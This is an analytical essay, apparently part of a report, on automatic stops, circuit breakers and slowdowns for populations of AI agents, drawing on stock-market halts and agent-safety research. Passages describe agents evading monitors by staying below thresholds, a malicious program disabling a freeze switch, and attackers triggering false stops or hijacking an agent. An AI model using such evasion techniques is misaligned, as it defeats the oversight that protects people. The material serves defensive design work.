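China's rule for market-wide trading halts lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it reached the first about 13 minutes after opening and the second a minute or two after trading resumed, so the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

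In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the US market-wide halt was triggered for the first time since the 2013 changes. It stopped trading for 15 minutes on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and the index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market without doing harm.

That record is better than China's, but it doesn't prove that the halts helped. The firms in the working group run the system or trade under it, and they had no similar days without halts for comparison. The halts gave people time to take in the news, but the news was still bad, and on three of the four days the S&P 500 closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

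### Rushing to beat a halt

A halt may also encourage the selling it is supposed to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt may sell while they still can, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, use a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a trading halt can push prices down even when traders behave rationally. In the model, an optimist and a pessimist disagree about how fast a company will grow, and the optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares. While the market is open, the optimist can manage the debt by selling some shares if the price falls. Once a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, the optimist can't sell, and a loan that was safe a minute earlier could lead to ruin. The optimist therefore has to sell the shares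 bought with borrowed money before the halt begins, and the price has to fall far enough for the pessimist to want them.

Everyone in the model can foresee this, so the price is already lower and more volatile on the way to the threshold. The extra volatility makes a halt more likely. A simple formula gives an idea of how much. For a price that moves randomly with no trend, the chance of falling at least d per cent at some point before the market closes is about

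P = 2 × Φ(−d / s),

where s is the standard deviation of the price change over the rest of the day and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that s is 2 per cent and that the first halt has just ended. The next US threshold is six points away, so the chance of reaching it is about 0.3 per cent. In China it was two points away, which gives 32 per cent. If fear of another halt raises s to 3 per cent, the chances become about 5 and 50 per cent.

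The thresholds may therefore have caused much of China's trouble because they were too close together, which would have led to frequent closures even if nobody had rushed to sell. The speed of the second fall on 7 January is better evidence of a magnet effect, since a price moving at random would rarely fall two percentage points in a minute or two. But sellers had had 15 minutes to build up orders, and they may have been reacting to the same bad news. March 2020 is not a good test either, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to anticipate them.

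A possible remedy is to base the trigger on volatility instead of a fixed fall in price. This should weaken the magnet effect, because traders would not know in advance the price at which trading will halt, and prices are less likely to reach a threshold that widens in turbulent periods. Some of the effect may remain, since traders can watch volatility rise and guess that a halt is near.

CME's pause avoids most of the problem in two other ways. It depends on stop orders that aren't shown in the public list of orders, so traders have little idea how close it is. It also lasts only seconds. The optimist in the model rushes to sell for fear of being trapped until the end of the day, and being trapped for five seconds is much less frightening. But five seconds leaves no time for people to discuss anything.

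### What carries over to populations of agents

CME could respond in milliseconds because every E-mini trade passed through its computers, which detected the danger, applied a rule and enforced it on everyone. Trading in US shares was harder to control in 2010 because it was spread across many venues. The NYSE handled 25 per cent of trading in its own listed companies in 2009, down from 79 per cent in 2005, so an effective pause had to cover the other venues too, which the SEC could order. Agents that work across several marketplaces, payment services and countries often have no common regulator. A marketplace that freezes its own agents may therefore only send the activity elsewhere, as critics feared the NYSE's slowdowns would do.

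Markets also have an unusually good trigger for halting trading, because a price is a single number that everybody can see at once, and a sudden fall in it is a large part of the harm. The restaurants whose agents paid a false bank account had no similar number to watch.

A short pause works better against some cascades than others. In the flash crash the problem was a temporary lack of buyers, and buyers could return within seconds. A pause might also help the electricity customers whose agents all switch supplier at once, because suppliers would have time to adjust their prices. It would help much less against a harmful plan that agents have adopted from one another. In the *AgentWorm* tests the planted instructions survived five restarts, so an affected agent would continue following them after a pause unless somebody used that time to remove them. Agents that can tell a freeze is coming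 may also rush their payments through before it starts.

Cancelling actions afterwards is harder still. In 2010, money and US shares changed hands three business days after a trade, so the exchanges could cancel the trade before then. Even so, Noll stressed that they had to cancel trades quickly. A marketplace for agents could do the same only if it delayed payments, and even then it could not cancel what agents had done outside it.

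Trading agents are the closest match, because they would use markets that already have these powers. In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In *Agents of change* (June 2026), its deputy governor Sarah Breeden names AI's hacking abilities as the most immediate concern for financial stability. She also warns that trading agents may respond in the same way to the same event and make market swings worse, especially if their goals have drifted from what their owners intended.

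The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden said the work could also examine whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a crash. Another option is to build public policy aims into the agents' objectives. These are questions for research, and the speech does not propose a threshold or say who would operate the switch.

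There may still be time to answer them, since Breeden says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she expects this could change quickly. She also mentions circuit breakers and kill switches, which would do different things. A circuit breaker stops trading but leaves the agents running, with whatever fault they have. A kill switch that turned off the agents would leave their owners with unmanaged positions while others could still trade.

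## Automatic stops and their false alarms

A population of agents rarely has a measure as clear as a share price to trigger an automatic stop. The stop's designers must therefore choose what to measure, how large a change triggers the stop, what the software does next, and how people take over.

### Mild action first

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an automatic stop for a marketplace of agents. Software watches for signs such as a sudden rise in how often agents deal with one another, a group of agents taking over an unusual share of a resource, or a burst of new tools. If a measurement crosses its limit, the software can act on a few fast-moving agents, on one part of the market, or on everyone. The harsher the action, the more a false alarm costs:

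| Action | Effect on a cascade | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Higher charges per transaction | Agents have a reason to act less often | Honest agents pay more |
| Rate limits | Each affected agent reaches fewer others per minute | Honest agents work more slowly |
| Isolation | Isolated agents cannot pass the harm on | Isolated agents lose work, and agents that rely on them have to wait |
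| Pause of all non-essential activity | Most spread within the marketplace stops | Nearly everyone waits for people to review the alarm |

Members have to agree beforehand which activity counts as essential. A hospital's oxygen order probably does, and a restaurant's vegetable order probably doesn't.

A pause also has to reach work that agents have delegated. If a purchasing agent has hired three others to compare prices, stopping it leaves those three running, so Tomašev and colleagues want the system to track every delegated task. A halt automatically starts a review, and full activity resumes only after the review has established what happened and, if necessary, contained it. Software can stop agents within seconds, but even after a false alarm, they can't fully resume work until the review is finished.

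The scheme is an untested proposal that sets no thresholds. It also assumes a marketplace closed off from the open internet, with every outside connection passing through a monitored gate. That would give the operator the kind of control CME had over E-mini trading. Reid and colleagues contrast shared environments, where members accept common rules, with open ones, where agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority could order a pause.

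### What ARIA measures

Researchers at the Spanish bank Santander have worked out the measurement in more detail. ARIA, a design for banks that de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) present in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, compares what the whole population is doing with what the bank expects it to do. The comparison produces one number:

M₂ = 1 − D / ln 2.

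Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of proportions differ. M₂ is 1 if the observed mix of actions matches the expected mix exactly, and 0 if the two have no action in common. Suppose purchasing agents normally send 80 per cent of their orders to existing suppliers and 20 per cent to new ones. A shift to a 50–50 split is a large change, but it lowers M₂ only from 1 to 0.93.

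ARIA's responses escalate from closer monitoring to reduced authority, isolation and finally a controlled shutdown. An agent's authority has five levels. At the lowest, a person reviews every output before it takes effect, and at the highest, people only check afterwards. A violation or an unusual shift in the population can lower an agent's level immediately, but raising it again requires documented human approval.

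De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues ran two simulations using simple programmed rules instead of language models. In one, 200 credit-scoring programs assessed two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had sparse credit records, which made its scores less certain. The programs penalized uncertainty more heavily as they responded to a shared signal about losses. No program broke its own equal-treatment rule, yet the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. With ARIA's monitoring and containment, the gap stayed at 5.2 points, just above the limit of 5. But the containment software had direct, immediate access to the true gap, and the researchers did not measure what its interventions would cost a bank.

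The other simulation tested how early M₂ warns of a violation. The population chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited, and the monitors sampled 400 decisions per time step. In half of the 200 runs, the mix of permitted actions changed for 70 steps before prohibited actions began to rise. M₂ typically warned 65 steps before prohibited actions reached the violation threshold, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. The simulation included the early change by design, so the result shows that M₂ can detect such a change, but not that real cascades begin with one.

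Both monitors were tuned to give a false alarm in no more than 5 per cent of the clean runs. With 300 steps per run, that is at most about one false alarm per 6,000 steps, or one every four days if a step lasts a minute.

M₂ would probably have missed the fraud against the restaurants, because their agents made the usual number of payments for the usual amounts and only the account was wrong. M₂ might well also have reacted to a harmless change, such as a rush of orders before Christmas.

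### Adding up the evidence

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues have yet to compare M₂ with simpler methods. One of these is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Each observation receives a score: the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the harmful pattern than under normal behaviour. A positive score is evidence of harm. The software adds up the scores, but never lets the sum S fall below zero:

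S(new) = max(0, S(old) + score).

It raises the alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold, h. S cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up a negative balance that would delay the alarm.

Suppose the software measures how busy an agent is, in standard deviations from its normal average, and the harmful pattern raises that average by one standard deviation. For normally distributed readings, the score is then the reading minus 0.5. Readings of −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.8 give scores of −0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.3. The running sum, which is reset to 0 whenever it would turn negative, is then 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5.

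Let K be the average score once the harm has begun, which is 0.5 here. The delay before the alarm is about h / K observations, and the mean time between false alarms is at least about e^h observations. A population that accepts one false alarm per thousand observations needs a height h of 6.9 and waits about 14 observations for the alarm. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer, at one per million observations, raises the height to 13.8 and only doubles the delay, to about 28 observations.

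A limit on single readings performs much worse against the same change, because it ignores everything that came before:

| False alarms | Delay with CUSUM | Delay with a limit on single readings |
|---|---|---|
| One per thousand observations | About 14 | About 55 |
| One per million observations | About 28 | About 11,000 |

One false alarm per thousand observations is far too many if each agent has its own detector. If 1,000 agents each produce one observation a minute, the population would average one false alarm every minute. With a rate of one per billion observations, the population would average one false alarm in just under two years, and the detection delay would be about 41 observations.

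Such delays are acceptable only if readings arrive often enough. If a single detector for the whole population gets one reading a minute, a 14-minute delay fits within the 23 minutes available in the 1,000-agent example, but a 28-minute delay does not.

A graded stop can use both thresholds, the lower one to trigger rate limits and the higher one to trigger a full pause. In that example, about 16 agents are affected after 14 minutes. If the software then imposes rate limits that halve the adoption rate, a little over 40 agents are affected when the full pause begins at 28 minutes, compared with nearly 200 without the limits. False alarms then trigger rate limits fairly often but full pauses very rarely. In practice, both alarms would probably come later, because a population-wide measurement changes little while only one or two agents are affected.

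### When the harm is new

Accuracy adds this little delay only when the designer knows what the harm looks like, because the score compares normal behaviour with one particular harmful pattern. If the harm raises the average by 0.4 standard deviations instead of one, the average score is slightly negative and the sum keeps dropping back to zero. With a height of 6.9, the alarm then takes about 120 observations to go off instead of 14. If the harm doesn't affect the measurement at all, only chance will set off the alarm.

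A population can prepare for many known patterns with little added delay. Running 100 detectors side by side, one for each pattern, means raising the alarm threshold by ln(100) = 4.6 to keep the same overall rate of false alarms, which adds about nine observations of delay. But this doesn't help against a pattern nobody has listed.

The software could instead look for any departure from normal, as M₂ does. It may then catch new kinds of harm, but it will also react to a model update, a public holiday or a sudden change in demand. The e^h formula no longer limits these false alarms, since it holds only if normal behaviour stays the same. Agents that run on the same model may also change their behaviour together for a harmless reason, which would set off many detectors at once.

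Checking a rule takes much less time than recognising harm. In Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity*, the agents' work can run 0.25 to 6.2 seconds ahead of the shared blockchain record, and a local freeze switch can stop them before the record catches up. The switch runs in the same environment as the programs it has to stop, and the paper acknowledges that a malicious program could disable it. Still, the delay is only seconds, whereas OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

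In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested their monitoring software in 1,000 simulated trials of agents that control robots. The software blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions but detected only 61.3 per cent of the violations that developed while an agent was working. When conditions drifted, unsafe activity continued in 22.2 per cent of cases. Simpler filters blocked unauthorised actions just as well but detected none of the violations in progress. The trials did not involve populations of agents, where evidence of a violation may be scattered among many owners.

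### AgentCity's freeze rule

Ruan and Zhang specify an automatic stop in enough detail to calculate its false alarms. Software converts an agent's behaviour into a list of numbers and measures their distance from that agent's usual numbers. The software freezes a task if this distance is more than two standard deviations above normal, if an agent makes more than 40 tool calls on the task, or if the task generates more than 120 messages. Only a person can release a frozen task.

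Repeated freezes trigger an emergency stop that applies to everyone. An agent with a poor reputation triggers it after three freezes in 20 minutes, an agent with the starting score after four, and an agent with a perfect score after six. Freezes that a person has marked as false alarms don't count.

The paper assumes that the distances follow a normal curve, so that 2.28 per cent of harmless checks exceed the limit. If the software checks 1,000 harmless agents once, it freezes about 23 of them. To reduce this number, *AgentCity* uses two scorers from different companies, OpenAI and Voyage AI, which must agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.0228² of cases, or about 0.5 per 1,000 checks. If they always err together, the second scorer changes nothing. In between, with p for the error rate and c for the correlation between the two scorers' errors, the share of false freezes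 is

p² + c × p(1 − p).

The effect on emergency stops is much larger. Suppose 1,000 harmless agents each have the starting score, run several tasks and are checked once a minute, and nobody has yet marked a freeze as false. The table shows the chance that at least one agent collects four false freezes within 20 minutes.

| Scorers | False freezes per 1,000 checks | Chance of a false emergency stop in 20 minutes |
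|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 23 | 62% |
| Two, independent | 0.5 | Less than one in a million |
| Two, with c = 0.3 | 7 | About 1% |
| Two that always err together | 23 | 62% |

A 1 per cent chance of a false emergency stop every 20 minutes amounts to nearly one a day, so even a moderate correlation between the scorers would make the system hard to use.

Requiring both scorers to agree before freezing a task also makes harm easier to hide, because an attacker has to fool only one of them. If either scorer could freeze a task alone, the attacker would have to fool both, but independent scorers would then cause about 45 false freezes per 1,000 checks.

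Ruan and Zhang have not yet measured the error rate. It could be well above 2.28 per cent, since distances cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail. For any distribution, at most 20 per cent of readings can lie two standard deviations or more above the average, so the worst case is 200 false freezes per 1,000 checks.

The people who review the freezes could quickly fall behind. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has one task and is checked once a minute, and seven reviewers each take five minutes to review a freeze. Together they can release 84 tasks an hour. The reviewers could keep up if the scorers were independent, but if the scorers always erred together, false freezes would pile up until only about 60 agents were still working. Reid and colleagues write that one of the main risks of systems with many agents is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

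The emergency rule is also a poor match for cascades, because it counts freezes separately for each agent. One faulty agent with four frozen tasks would stop every agent. But if a harmful plan spread to 500 agents and each had one task frozen, there would be no emergency stop, and agents not yet checked could carry on.

Counting how many different agents have frozen tasks would work better. With independent scorers, the chance of eight or more false freezes in one round of 1,000 checks is about one in 12 million, so eight would be strong evidence that something had changed. But the count would miss a cascade among agents that are behaving normally, as the high-frequency traders largely were in the flash crash.

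### Setting off a stop on purpose

Some people would gain from a halt. A seller might want to hold up a rival's deliveries, or a trader might want to stop a price from moving. A thief could also set off so many false alarms that reviewers start releasing frozen tasks without checking them properly.

In *AgentCity*, an agent with the starting score could stop every agent by winning four small tasks and making 41 tool calls on each within 20 minutes. At the prototype's prices, the agent's owner would pay a deposit of about $2.50 to register and lose about 25 cents for each failed task. Ruan and Zhang intend these amounts only for the prototype. For real use, they suggest a registration deposit of 10 per cent of a job's value, or $10,000 for a $100,000 job.

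An attacker might also be able to freeze somebody else's work by flooding a shared task, because the limit of 120 messages applies to the whole task, not to each sender.

One remedy is to give reputable agents higher thresholds, as *AgentCity* does for emergency stops. This makes it harder for an attacker to cause a stop by provoking freezes in an established agent, and an honest agent with a long record can have a few false alarms without shutting down the market. But an attacker can use new agents, which have a lower threshold.

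The higher threshold also helps anyone who hijacks a trusted agent, or an owner who built up trust in order to abuse it. An agent with a perfect score can have five tasks frozen without triggering an emergency stop, while one with a poor score can have only two. *AgentCity* limits the danger by applying the same two-standard-deviation rule to every agent, so the software still freezes each suspicious task.

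A population that relaxed that rule as well would take a greater risk. With one scorer, raising the limit from two to three standard deviations for reputable agents would cut false freezes from 23 to about 1.3 per 1,000 checks. But if a hijacked agent's behaviour shifted by two standard deviations on average, the software would catch it in 16 per cent of checks instead of 50.

Agents can also avoid a stop by staying just below its threshold. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, for example by spacing out bursts of transactions, and propose hidden triggers that change over time. Hidden triggers would also weaken the magnet effect. But members could not check whether the operator applied them fairly, and owners would find it hard to contest a stop. *AgentCity* instead puts its rules on a public blockchain, where anyone can read them, including attackers.

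CUSUM makes it harder for an agent to hide below a known threshold. An agent that always stays 1.9 standard deviations above its usual behaviour never triggers the two-standard-deviation rule. Under the CUSUM rule with a height of 6.9, each reading adds 1.4 to the sum, and the fifth sets off the alarm. To avoid detection for long, the agent would have to keep its average reading less than about half a standard deviation above usual, which would probably limit how much harm it could do.

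## Slowing agents down to gain time

An automatic stop has to detect a cascade before it can act. A population can avoid that problem by keeping its agents slow all the time, so that an ordinary vote or ruling can finish before harm spreads too far. It can delay when actions take effect, limit how many new contacts an agent makes, charge for each interaction, or divide the agents into compartments.

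### Why small restrictions gain so little

In the 1,000-agent example, the adoption rate is 0.25 per minute, the recovery rate is 0.05, and the population has about 23 minutes before 100 agents are affected. If a restriction cuts the adoption rate by a share k, the time budget becomes

D* = ln(100) / (0.25 × (1 − k) − 0.05).

| Cut in the adoption rate | Growth rate per minute | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
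| None | 0.2 | 23 minutes |
| 25% | 0.1375 | 33 minutes |
| 50% | 0.075 | 61 minutes |
| 70% | 0.025 | 3 hours |
| 75% | 0.0125 | 6 hours |
| 78.7% | 0.003 | 24 hours |
| More than 80% | Below zero | No limit, because the cascade dies out |

Cutting adoptions by 25 per cent gains only ten minutes, while raising the cut from 50 to 75 per cent gains five hours. Without a cut, adoptions outnumber recoveries five to one, so the cascade still grows quickly after a 25 per cent cut. When the cut is near 80 per cent, adoptions and recoveries almost cancel out, so a small further cut removes most of the remaining growth.

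The cut needed to end the cascade is 1 − g/b, which depends only on the reproduction number, b/g. The cut is 80 per cent for a reproduction number of 5 and 50 per cent for a reproduction number of 2, whether agents influence each other within minutes or days.

A population shouldn't aim for a cut of exactly 78.7 per cent. If affected agents took 25 minutes to recover instead of 20, the same cut would leave about six hours instead of 24. The formula also slightly overestimates the spread, because it ignores affected agents meeting others that are already affected. With that correction, a 78.7 per cent cut would hold the number of affected agents at about 60, below the limit of 100.

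Faster clean-up makes a restriction more effective. Doubling the recovery rate alone extends the budget to only 31 minutes, but combining it with a 50 per cent cut in the adoption rate extends the budget to about three hours.

### Delaying messages and delaying their effects

Suppose that every message between agents takes d minutes to arrive. The growth rate is then the solution of

r = b × e^(−rd) − g.

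With a ten-minute delay, r falls from 0.2 to about 0.072, and the number of affected agents reaches 100 after about 75 minutes. But each affected agent still eventually wins over five others. Even with a one-day delay, one case could lead to five new cases after a day, 25 more after two days and 125 more after three. Delaying messages only postpones a cascade unless somebody uses the time to inspect the messages and remove the harmful ones.

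Delaying only the final action gains time without slowing communication between agents. If payments wait 24 hours and their owners can cancel them, the money is safe for a day however fast the harmful instructions spread. This gains as much time as cutting the adoption rate by 78.7 per cent. Reid and colleagues recommend such clearance periods for deals between organisations, and cancellation periods for high-value commitments.

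Markets may also benefit if agents decide less often. In a simulated crash by Wang and Saxena, the market fell 17.3 per cent when 400 AI traders made a decision every 240 seconds. When they decided every 60 seconds, they sold sooner and the market fell 35.9 per cent. Safeguards still had to be quick. With a fast path for reacting and a rule that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent of a full position, the market fell 9.2 per cent.

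Giving all agents the same delay does little to stop them from acting at once when they respond to the same signal. If thousands of shopping agents decide at noon to switch electricity supplier and each must wait an hour, they all switch at one o'clock. The supplier gets an hour's warning, but only delays of different lengths would spread out the switches.

A delay also doesn't help if it ends before anyone notices the harm. OpenAI took more than a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so a one-day hold on their actions would have ended before anyone knew to intervene.

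### The DAO's waiting period

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. By the end of May 2016 its members had put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. A member who disagreed with the others could split off and take their share into a new fund. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in this feature to withdraw the same share repeatedly. Within hours the attacker had taken about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total.

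But the ether had only moved into a new fund with the same rules. Nobody could pay money out of a new fund for its first 27 days, and after that a payment required a proposal with at least two weeks of debate. During that time the attacker couldn't spend the stolen ether, which everyone could see on the public ledger.

This left time for several responses. On 21 June a group of friendly programmers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Ethereum's developers proposed that the computers running the network refuse to process transactions involving the stolen money. Researchers then found that this would let attackers overload the network, and the developers dropped the idea before the end of June.

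They turned to a change in Ethereum itself that would move the ether to a program from which The DAO's members could reclaim it. Supporters and opponents argued for weeks. In an informal poll weighted by ether, 87 per cent of the vote favoured the change, but voters held only about 5.5 per cent of all ether. The change took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. A minority rejected it and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

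With only a day to act, the developers might have released the flawed first plan or done nothing. Without any waiting period, the attacker could have sold the ether at once, and recovering it would have meant taking it from innocent buyers. The delay worked because people noticed the theft within hours and because the program that held the money enforced the waiting period, so the attacker could not withdraw the money sooner.

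### Limiting new contacts

Computer scientists tried contact limits against worms more than 20 years ago. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected computer tries to reach as many different machines as possible, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. A limit on new contacts should therefore slow a worm without disturbing normal work.

In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) built software that keeps a list of the five machines a computer contacted most recently and lets it connect to them immediately. The software puts connections to any other machine in a queue and releases one destination per second. If the queue reaches 100, it blocks all further connections. The Nimda worm filled the queue in a quarter of a second, after making only one connection. A slower test worm, which tried 20 connections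 a second, filled it in about five seconds and made five connections.

They also released Nimda on a network of 16 machines and repeated each test ten times:

| Machines with the throttle | Spread of the worm |
|---|---|
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes |
| 25% or 50% | No slower |
| 75% | About half the machines in 20 minutes, and not all of them after 70 |
| All | None |

The throttle stops a machine from spreading the worm but not from catching it, so a few unprotected machines can infect the rest. Wang and Saxena found a similar problem with a rule that makes trading agents confirm news with another source before acting on it. The rule prevented a fake headline from causing a crash when every agent followed it. When a random quarter of the 800 agents didn't follow it, the headline caused a crash in at least 80 per cent of runs.

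The throttle barely affected normal users. Early trials on researchers' own computers brought no complaints, and in recorded office traffic the software delayed only a minority of connections and flagged none as a worm. But this depends on worms behaving very differently from people. In the 1,000-agent example, an affected agent wins over another only once every four minutes, so a limit of one new contact per second would have no effect.

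The limit would have to be much tighter. If half of the agents that receive the harmful instructions adopt them, each affected agent must reach fewer than one new agent every ten minutes for the cascade to die out. A legitimate purchasing agent requesting quotes from 20 unfamiliar suppliers would then need more than three hours. The limit would also fail to stop harm that passes between regular contacts, such as the planted instructions that spread through files shared by colleagues.

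Messaging services have applied similar limits to people. In 2019 WhatsApp limited its users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. In April 2020 it reduced this to one chat for messages that had been through a long chain of forwards, and later said that the number of such messages had fallen by 70 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the messages did. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), de Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated forwarding limits and found that they delayed false stories considerably but did not stop the most contagious ones. The formula predicts this when a restriction lowers the adoption rate but leaves it above the recovery rate.

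### Charging for interactions

An agent can send a message for almost nothing, so it has little reason to limit how many it sends. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions. The taxes should discourage agents from haggling by brute force or constantly querying each other's systems. At one cent per message, the owner of an honest agent that sends 200 messages a day would pay $2 a day, while a spammer that sends a million would pay $10,000.

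A charge per message does less to discourage a cascade, because most of the messages are paid for by the owners of the affected agents and not by the attacker. If half of the recipients adopt the harmful instructions, spreading them to 100 agents takes about 200 messages. These cost $2 in total, split among many owners who may not notice. The charge would slow the spread only if each agent had a small fixed budget for messages and had to stop when it ran out, in which case it would act as another contact limit.

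Tomašev and colleagues also propose a fee for adding material to a shared database. The more the material resembles what is already there, the higher the fee. They intend it to reduce clutter, but it might also make self-copying instructions expensive to spread. An attacker could try to avoid the higher fee by having each agent reword the instructions.

### Dividing the population into compartments

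If the 1,000 agents work in 20 sealed compartments of 50, a cascade that starts in one compartment levels off at about 40 affected agents. It never reaches the limit of 100, so the vote can take any length of time.

Even small leaks undo much of this. Once 40 agents are affected, they make about ten attempts a minute to win over others. If one attempt in 100 crosses into another compartment, the harm reaches a new compartment about every ten minutes, and the total number of affected agents passes 100 after roughly 50 minutes. To limit crossings to one a day, the barriers would have to stop all but one attempt in 14,400.

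Some barriers disrupt little work because they block connections nobody needs. Wu and colleagues tested the coding agent whose supposedly separate environments could exchange data, and found that switching off the receiving environment's network blocked the exchange without affecting local work there. Another system gave each project its own network by default, and their attempt to read data between projects failed.

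Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless. They propose sub-markets where, for example, an agent that runs code must go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach an agent that handles data. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they add that agents could use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, to stop a crisis among agents from spreading to the wider economy. Harm is also likely to spread through shared memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that such memory affects how fast a compromise travels and makes the damage much harder to undo.

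### What agents lose when they communicate less

Agents also use their connections to cooperate. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) builds on an experiment with the Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best if they all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In that experiment, cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent when language models could talk before choosing.

Removing only some connections may reduce performance much less. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a method that removes the less useful message links, which reduces computing costs with a small loss of accuracy on a general-knowledge test. With another method, removing more agents and links lowered average scores. The safest arrangement varied with the task. When one agent in a group was an attacker, groups that passed messages along a chain did better on factual and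 common-sense questions, but groups in which every agent could message every other did better on mathematics.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared several defences in teams of agents working on a shared product. Monitoring the agents or controlling their connections stopped some of the spread, but often left the team without a usable result. Filtering individual unsafe claims out of messages, without changing the connections, preserved usable work in more of the attacks. Almost every agent in such a team depends on the others. Restrictions may disrupt less work in a marketplace where most agents don't need to communicate.

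### Losing business to faster agents

Slower agents may lose customers. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that safety checks can make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, and suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more. Certificates may not be enough if buyers choose whichever agent answers first.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI assistants bought from AI sellers, the assistants accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and at least 4.5 times as often as the third. A seller whose agent stopped for a one-minute safety check could therefore lose most of its sales to faster rivals. These were 2025 models, but *PriceBench* (2026) still tests whether a model simply takes the first offer before trying to measure what it prefers.

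A marketplace can remove this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them to the buyer together. Stock markets could similarly use frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short time and then execute them together, so that traders compete on price rather than speed. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) warns that agents may adapt to such rules, for instance by strategically holding back orders or withdrawing from the market when others need them.

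Buyers and sellers may also leave for a marketplace without delays, and other agents can lure them away. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers hijacked an OpenClaw agent and made it accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram, outside the channels its owner controlled. A delay is harder to avoid if it applies to the bank account or database that the agents need, as it did in The DAO.

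Some legitimate work can't wait. A security agent may have only minutes to block an intruder, and in the 2010 flash crash prices recovered only because buyers came back quickly. The programmers who rescued The DAO's remaining ether could act because its rules delayed payments out of a new fund but not transfers into one. A waiting period can also delay a repair, as it did in 2021 when Compound was losing tokens.

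### Delaying only large or irreversible actions

A population can avoid most of these drawbacks by delaying only the actions that would do serious or permanent harm. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations identify high-consequence actions, such as purchases above a certain value, and require human approval for them. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take more than 100 full-time staff, while reviewing the most serious 2 per cent would take about two.

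A threshold for each payment isn't enough, because a cascade can do great harm through small actions. If payments above $500 have to wait, 100 affected agents can each send a thief $400 at once, a total of $40,000. The marketplace could instead count everything that its members pay to the same new account and hold further payments once the total passes $500. The one-day hold on newly changed accounts, which would have helped the restaurants, delays few legitimate payments because honest suppliers rarely change banks.

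The size of an action is also a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. A message containing one patient's file may cost nothing to send, but nobody can reliably get the file back, so the message needs a check before it is sent.

A hold on payments doesn't stop the harmful instructions from spreading. In the 1,000-agent example, about 800 agents could be affected within an hour, all with payments waiting to go out. The population would have the rest of the day to cancel those payments and remove the instructions from the affected agents, which could otherwise order new payments.

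## Small bodies with emergency powers

A one-day hold on payments helps only if somebody can cancel the harmful ones before it ends. A vote of all members may take weeks, so many blockchain organisations authorise a few people to act immediately. In April 2026 an attacker took about $292 million from one such organisation, KelpDAO, and emergency bodies at two others responded. One acted after 77 minutes, too late to stop the loans that caused most of the damage. The other took 58 hours but still caught $71 million.

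### How the delegation works

Arbitrum, whose ordinary software changes take at least 42 days, has a Security Council for emergencies. Token holders elect its 12 members, six at a time. If nine members agree, the Council can change the network's software without a waiting period. Arbitrum's constitution reserves this power for a true security emergency, such as a critical flaw in the software, and requires the Council to publish a report afterwards. Token holders can remove a councillor early or vote to reduce the Council's powers.

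The number of councillors who must agree is a compromise between speed and safety. Suppose each of the 12 is 80 per cent likely to answer an emergency call within an hour. There is then a 79 per cent chance that at least nine will answer in time, and a 98 per cent chance that at least seven will. But with a threshold of seven, an attacker needs to deceive or bribe only seven people instead of nine. However, requiring nine lets any four councillors block a response.

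The population must also decide what happens to a suspension if members take no further action. If it lapses after a day unless members renew it, a failed vote ends it, but if it lasts until members lift it, a failed vote keeps it in place. When many members don't vote, this rule may affect the outcome more than members' opinions do.

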